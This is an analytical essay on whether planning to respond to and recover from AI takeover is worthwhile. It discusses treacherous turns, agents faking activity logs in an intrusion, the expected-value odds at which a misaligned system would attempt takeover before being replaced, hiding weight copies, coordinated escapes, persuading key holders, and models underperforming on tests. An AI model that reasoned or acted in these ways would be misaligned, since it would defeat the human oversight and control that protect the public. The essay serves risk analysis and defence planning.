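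Having only one attempt is not alarming in itself. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because the water might contain a deadly poison, but hardly anyone worries because poison is so unlikely. The sceptical argument therefore also has to show that failure is reasonably likely, and to show this it relies heavily on its premises about motive.

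A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls its central thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Emergency planning has little bearing on the first question but could affect the answers to the other two.

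A useful reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story has to work against a whole class of takeovers. Finding an implausible step in the story is not enough, because the book's online *Resources for Part II* describe it as one of many ways events could go and say that it "isn't a prediction".

### Warnings from weaker systems

Many researchers expect dangerous behaviour to appear first in systems that are too weak to hide it or to win. A readers' discussion of *Irretrievability* quotes two of them, Paul Christiano and Sam Marks. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about controlling AI from experiments and trial and error. Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it competently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit that description, since they faked parts of their activity logs but the company still discovered the intrusion.

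Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Engineers landed astronauts on the moon on the first attempt because they had learned enough from lower-stakes tests. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* applies similar reasoning to early artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It argues that developers can catch and fix a misaligned model even if nobody knows how to reliably give such a system the right goals.

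Sceptics reply that people will learn something from weaker systems but perhaps not enough. One participant in the readers' discussion gives the analogy of a painter who has to pay the rent and asks whether she will sell enough paintings this month. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money does not answer her question.

The doubt about recovery planning comes from the difference between a system that could take over and one that could not. A commenter in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that only the stronger system has much incentive to defect, so tests on the weaker one are a poor guide to how the stronger one will behave. The commenter admits that people who disagree about this may simply have different intuitions. Developers who correct every clumsy deception they find might also leave models with deceptions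 that are harder to find.

The evidence from 2026 supports the first half of the optimistic reply, because weaker systems have misbehaved in ways that people noticed. It cannot show whether a method that corrects those systems would also work on a superintelligence. A warning is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff did not do so on June 27. Practising the response to weaker systems makes people more likely to use the warnings they get, so it is worthwhile even for someone who accepts most of the sceptical argument.

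### Systems that act too early

The treacherous turn also requires an AI to wait until people can no longer defeat it. Developers replace their models often, and a model with unusual goals may expect its successor to have different ones. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that knows it will soon be replaced might take significant risks. It might then attempt a takeover while people could still defeat it, which would make a containment plan useful.

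The odds a system should accept in attempting a takeover depend on what it expects if it doesn't try. Suppose that, by the system's own goals, a successful takeover is worth 100, a failed attempt 0 and quiet replacement 2. Any attempt with more than a 2 percent chance of success is better than waiting for replacement. If the system expects to stay in service and achieve 40 without a takeover, it should wait until its chance exceeds 40 percent. A system with a shorter expected future should therefore accept worse odds, which makes responders more likely to face an attempt that fails.

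A sceptic can answer that replacement might not put much pressure on the system. It could hide a copy of its weights and wait. If it helped to train its successor, it might try to pass on its goals and so lose little by being replaced. Even a failed takeover attempt could kill many people. And people would still be at risk from a system that waited, even if others acted early.

The outcome may also not depend on the patience of a single system. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AI agents could be in a position to take over. One agent might be able to do it alone, or several might be able to do it by coordinating. Several agents might also overwhelm people without coordinating, by seizing power either at about the same time or over a longer period.

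Emergency response is most likely to work when escape attempts are spread out over time. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent escapes from a developer and begins copying itself in one country, and later a second agent does the same in another. If the escapes are six months apart, people have time to deal with the first agent and recover before the second one escapes, but if they are only a few days apart, both agents may be at large together. Recovering quickly from each incident could therefore prevent separate failures from becoming a permanent loss of control.

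Carlsmith notes that a war, a disaster or one AI agent's rebellion could give other agents a reason to seize power at the same time. A national network or power shutdown might have the same effect if it weakened the monitoring of every other AI system. Officials who plan such a shutdown should therefore decide beforehand which other powerful models to pause.

### Physical limits

Even a superintelligence is bound by mathematics and physics. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, argue from this that reliable safeguards may be feasible and that people should treat superintelligence as an extreme case of an ordinary security problem. They call this a hypothesis and do not claim that any defence would be perfect.

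In one example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI system called AIvan is trying to read. If AIvan can find keys stored on a networked computer, Alice and Bob move them offline. If AIvan can pick up stray signals from their equipment, they put it inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. They switch to encryption that a quantum computer should not be able to break. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. To anyone without the key, every message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so AIvan cannot work out which one Alice sent, however intelligent it is.

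AIvan could still try to persuade somebody to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and may lead to detection, especially if several people have to agree. Suppose AIvan needs approval from three people and has an independent 20 percent chance of persuading each. Its chance of persuading all three would be 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, and any failed attempt could alert somebody.

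*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to the RAND report that Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise, is much less optimistic. It points out that people have already defeated several of the suggested safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for example, reached equipment that Iran had kept off outside networks. People can also get around encryption and shielded rooms by manipulating those who have access. The reply considers the use of several guardians the stronger part of the report, but doubts that together they could be made as reliable as the report suggests.

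One reason for doubt is that the guardians' decisions may not be independent. If all three take instructions from the same director, one good forgery could persuade them all, and AIvan's chance of success would stay near 20 percent instead of falling to 0.8 percent. Approval by several people works better when they use different sources of information and at least one of them can inspect the situation in person.

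People may also be wrong about what the limits are. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recounts that the designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb expected a blast of 6 megatons in 1954 and got 15. The explosion broke no law of physics, but the designers had underestimated how much one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute. A superintelligence might find many such gaps in people's understanding. *Hardening against AI takeover* also warns that it could develop weapons based on new science, which encryption would not stop.

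Physical limits are most convincing when they apply to one particular action. A remote attacker cannot close a circuit breaker that has no motor or network connection unless it gets a person or a machine to do it. But no law of nature forbids a takeover, which could happen in many ways. To use physical limits as a general defence, people would have to know which actions every feasible takeover requires and block enough of them in time. Repeatedly checking those safeguards might take years, which would be too slow if AI systems improved very quickly.

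### Resilience as prevention

A society that is hard to take over can prevent an unrecoverable failure even after an AI system has escaped. Gruetzemacher argues that people can do this without outsmarting a superintelligence, by closing off the methods of attack that are certain to succeed and leaving only uncertain ones, such as persuading many people. He suggests physical controls on robots and power stations, as well as monitoring of the equipment needed to engineer a pathogen. This monitoring would also hinder terrorists.

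He expects such measures to deter some systems as well. A system considering a takeover has to estimate its chance of success, and it should be less willing to try if hospitals can run without the networks and officials can tolerate shutting them down. A threat to cut the power is not credible if everyone knows the government could not bear the consequences. Stocks of food and medicine could therefore help prevent an attempt, as well as help people after one.

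Deterrence is the best argument for some recovery planning even if nobody could recover from a completed takeover, but it works only on a system that has something to lose. In the illustration above, a system that expects to be replaced accepts almost any odds. A patient system might respond to stronger defences by waiting until it could overcome them, which would make its eventual attempt more dangerous. Deterrence gains time, but that helps only if defences improve faster than the system does.

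Gruetzemacher also concedes that someone would have to list every assumption that recovery depends on, probably with the help of many experts, and keep the list up to date. He is not sure which organisation could do it. Defenders would have to protect every item, and missing one might be enough to allow a takeover.

If ordinary defences are not enough, people may need other AI systems to restrain a superintelligence. Carlsmith's *Option control* examines the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage. But the agents used for defence might then be able to take over by coordinating with each other or with the system they were guarding against. Carlsmith's essay on first critical tries suggests reducing this danger with tools that are not agents, technology whose behaviour people can verify, and limits on communication between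 agents. These measures are easier to arrange before anyone depends on the defending agents.

### How much a better response is worth

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), provide a way to compare prevention with what comes afterwards. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows humanity to survive if it does. The probability of extinction is

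*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the probability that prevention fails, *g* the probability that response then fails, and *e* the probability that resilience fails as well. Halving any of the three halves *p*, so they advise planners to ask which one they can halve most often for the money.

When a layer of defence is almost certain to fail, its chance of failure is often the hardest to halve. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for example, nobody can do much to keep the damage from becoming global. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend nothing on such "futile responses", and would fund ways to deflect asteroids and to grow food after an impact. For most dangers, though, they think a large enough budget should cover all three layers (prevention, response and resilience), because the cheapest improvements in each soon run out.

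A hostile superintelligence may be a harder case than an asteroid because it could also weaken resilience. An agent that wanted to kill everyone could anticipate where people would hide. On the most pessimistic assumptions, *g* and *e* are both close to 1, so only prevention is worth much. If the danger grew in many smaller steps, as an epidemic does, there would be more chances to respond. For such dangers, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting them early, making plans that people can carry out quickly, and protecting those plans from the disaster itself. For example, instructions for a power cut should not be stored only on a computer.

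Extinction is narrower than unrecoverable failure, which includes a future where people survive but never regain control. **The following illustration** covers the wider case. Let *f* be the probability of a serious loss of control, *u* the share of such failures that no response could reverse, and *r* the probability that responders succeed in the remaining cases. The risk of a failure from which people do not recover is

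*f* × [*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)].

Suppose *f* is 0.1 and better planning raises *r* from 0.3 to 0.6. If only a fifth of failures are unrecoverable, the risk falls from 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.076 to 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.052. The table compares this with a case in which almost all failures are unrecoverable. None of the numbers is an estimate of the real risk.

| Unrecoverable share, *u* | Risk when *r* = 0.3 | Risk when *r* = 0.6 | Reduction | Increase in *f* that cancels the gain |
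|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.076 | 0.052 | 32% | About 46% |
| 0.95 | 0.0985 | 0.097 | 1.5% | About 1.5% |

The same improvement in response reduces risk sixteen times as much in the first case as in the second. When *u* is 0.95, even a perfect response would leave a risk of 0.095. Halving *f* would halve the risk in either case, so prevention keeps its value even when recovery is impossible.

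The last column concerns false assurance. An emergency plan may make a developer feel safe enough to train a more dangerous model, or lead a regulator to permit it. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a related "dangerous valley", in which a safety improvement makes a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for society. A fantasy document could have the same effect without improving safety.

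With *u* at 0.2, false assurance would have to raise the probability of failure from 10 percent to about 14.6 percent to cancel the benefit of the plan. Someone might notice such a large change in a developer's behaviour. With *u* at 0.95, an increase to about 10.15 percent would be enough, and nobody could measure that. A regulator who thinks most failures would be unrecoverable should therefore never accept a better recovery plan as a reason to allow a more dangerous system.

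Few people can be sure which row of the table applies. Someone who considered the two rows equally likely would use an average *u* of 0.575, and better planning would then reduce the risk from about 0.087 to 0.0745, or by almost 15 percent. This reduction is worth having if the plan costs little and does not encourage recklessness. Someone would have to be very confident in the sceptical argument to dismiss response planning altogether.

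Resilience also lowers the risk, by making some otherwise unrecoverable failures recoverable. Suppose it lowers *u* from 0.95 to 0.8. With *r* still at 0.3, the risk falls from 0.0985 to 0.094. If *r* also rises to 0.6, the risk falls to 0.088. The total reduction of 0.0105 is larger than the 0.006 obtained by adding the effects of each change alone, because a better response helps more when more failures are recoverable.

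### Licensing a system when no protective action exists

If no measure could protect anyone from a superintelligence, an authority applying the NRC's licensing condition to AI could never find reasonable assurance that the public would be protected. Nuclear practice has precedents for three decisions the authority might then make.

#### Refusing permission

Refusing a license is the most direct way to apply the rule. Regulators can refuse to license a reactor without proving that it would have an accident. A refusal can also be reversed, unlike an unrecoverable failure. If researchers later find a reliable protective measure, the developer can apply again.

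People could lose a great deal if the system would have been safe, since they would go without the medicines or other discoveries it might have produced. The authority would also have to judge whether a model would be a superintelligence before training began, because even a model used only inside the company could escape. At that point, nobody could be sure what the model would be able to do.

#### Demanding much stronger prevention

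Engineers already rely on preventing a reactor's steel pressure vessel from breaking, since later protections might not work if it did. A regulator could similarly permit an AI system if its developer showed that loss of control was extraordinarily unlikely. People could then benefit from the system without relying on a recovery plan that nobody believed would work.

The developer would struggle to produce the evidence. To show from trials alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of failure was below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials would require a system capable of taking over, so the testing itself would risk a takeover. Engineers can inspect the steel in a pressure vessel and calculate how much stress it will bear. Until they understand the inside of an AI model about as well, a developer probably could not meet the standard,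 and the requirement would amount to a refusal.

#### Limiting capability to what people can contain

Nuclear regulators require less offsite planning for small reactors and low-power tests, because less radioactive material could escape. An AI authority could likewise allow only systems no more capable than those responders have shown they can stop. This would keep *u* in the illustration low enough for emergency planning to work. Developers would also have a commercial reason to improve containment, because better containment would allow them to build more capable models.

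The limit need not depend only on how intelligent a model is. Stix and colleagues recommend controlling where people use an AI system, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. They argue that these controls would help even if developers learned to give AI systems the right goals, because an ordinary malfunction could still cause a loss of control in a system with enough access. They expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which disaster is avoided only because no such trigger has occurred. To keep that state from turning into a disaster, they suggest, among other measures, emergency plans that people can easily put into effect.

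Limits are hard to measure, however. A model may perform below its ability in a test, and better software tools can make the same weights more capable a year later. The authority would need a wide margin, and would have to lower the limit if drills showed that containment worked less well than expected. A sceptic would add that a sudden jump in capability might exceed the margin without warning. Even so, this is the most practical of the three decisions while people can still contain the strongest systems, because regulators can test containment in drills. For systems beyond that level, the only options left would be refusal or much stronger prevention.

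#### Rivals that build anyway

One objection to all three decisions is that a rival developer, perhaps in another country, may build the system anyway. Refusing to build it would then give up the benefits without removing the danger. Stricter prevention slows down a careful developer and may let a careless one finish first. A limit on capability does not protect anyone from a foreign system that exceeds it.

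The strength of the objection depends partly on how many rivals there are. Suppose each developer that builds a superintelligence has an independent 10 percent chance of causing an unrecoverable failure. With two developers, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, and stopping one reduces it to 10 percent. With eleven developers, it is about 69 percent, and stopping one reduces it only to about 65 percent. A national refusal can therefore reduce the risk much more when only a few companies can build such a system than when many can.

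The objection is more serious if the first safe superintelligence could protect everyone from later ones, because stopping a careful developer might increase the total risk. But the authority would have to trust that developer's system with a decisive advantage, even though the developer had failed to show that anyone could recover if that trust was misplaced.

Governments could try to stop each other's developers by agreement, with inspections to verify compliance. They could also threaten to sabotage any project that seemed close to superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the basic threat of sabotage is not credible. If neither approach works, a country that refuses to license a superintelligence may still have to live with one built by someone else.

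That country would need resilience more than ever. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends measures to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, without trying to win it or slow it down. A licence condition binds only the developers under the authority's control, but food stocks and power stations that people can operate by hand could help no matter who built the system, as long as it had not already gained a decisive advantage.
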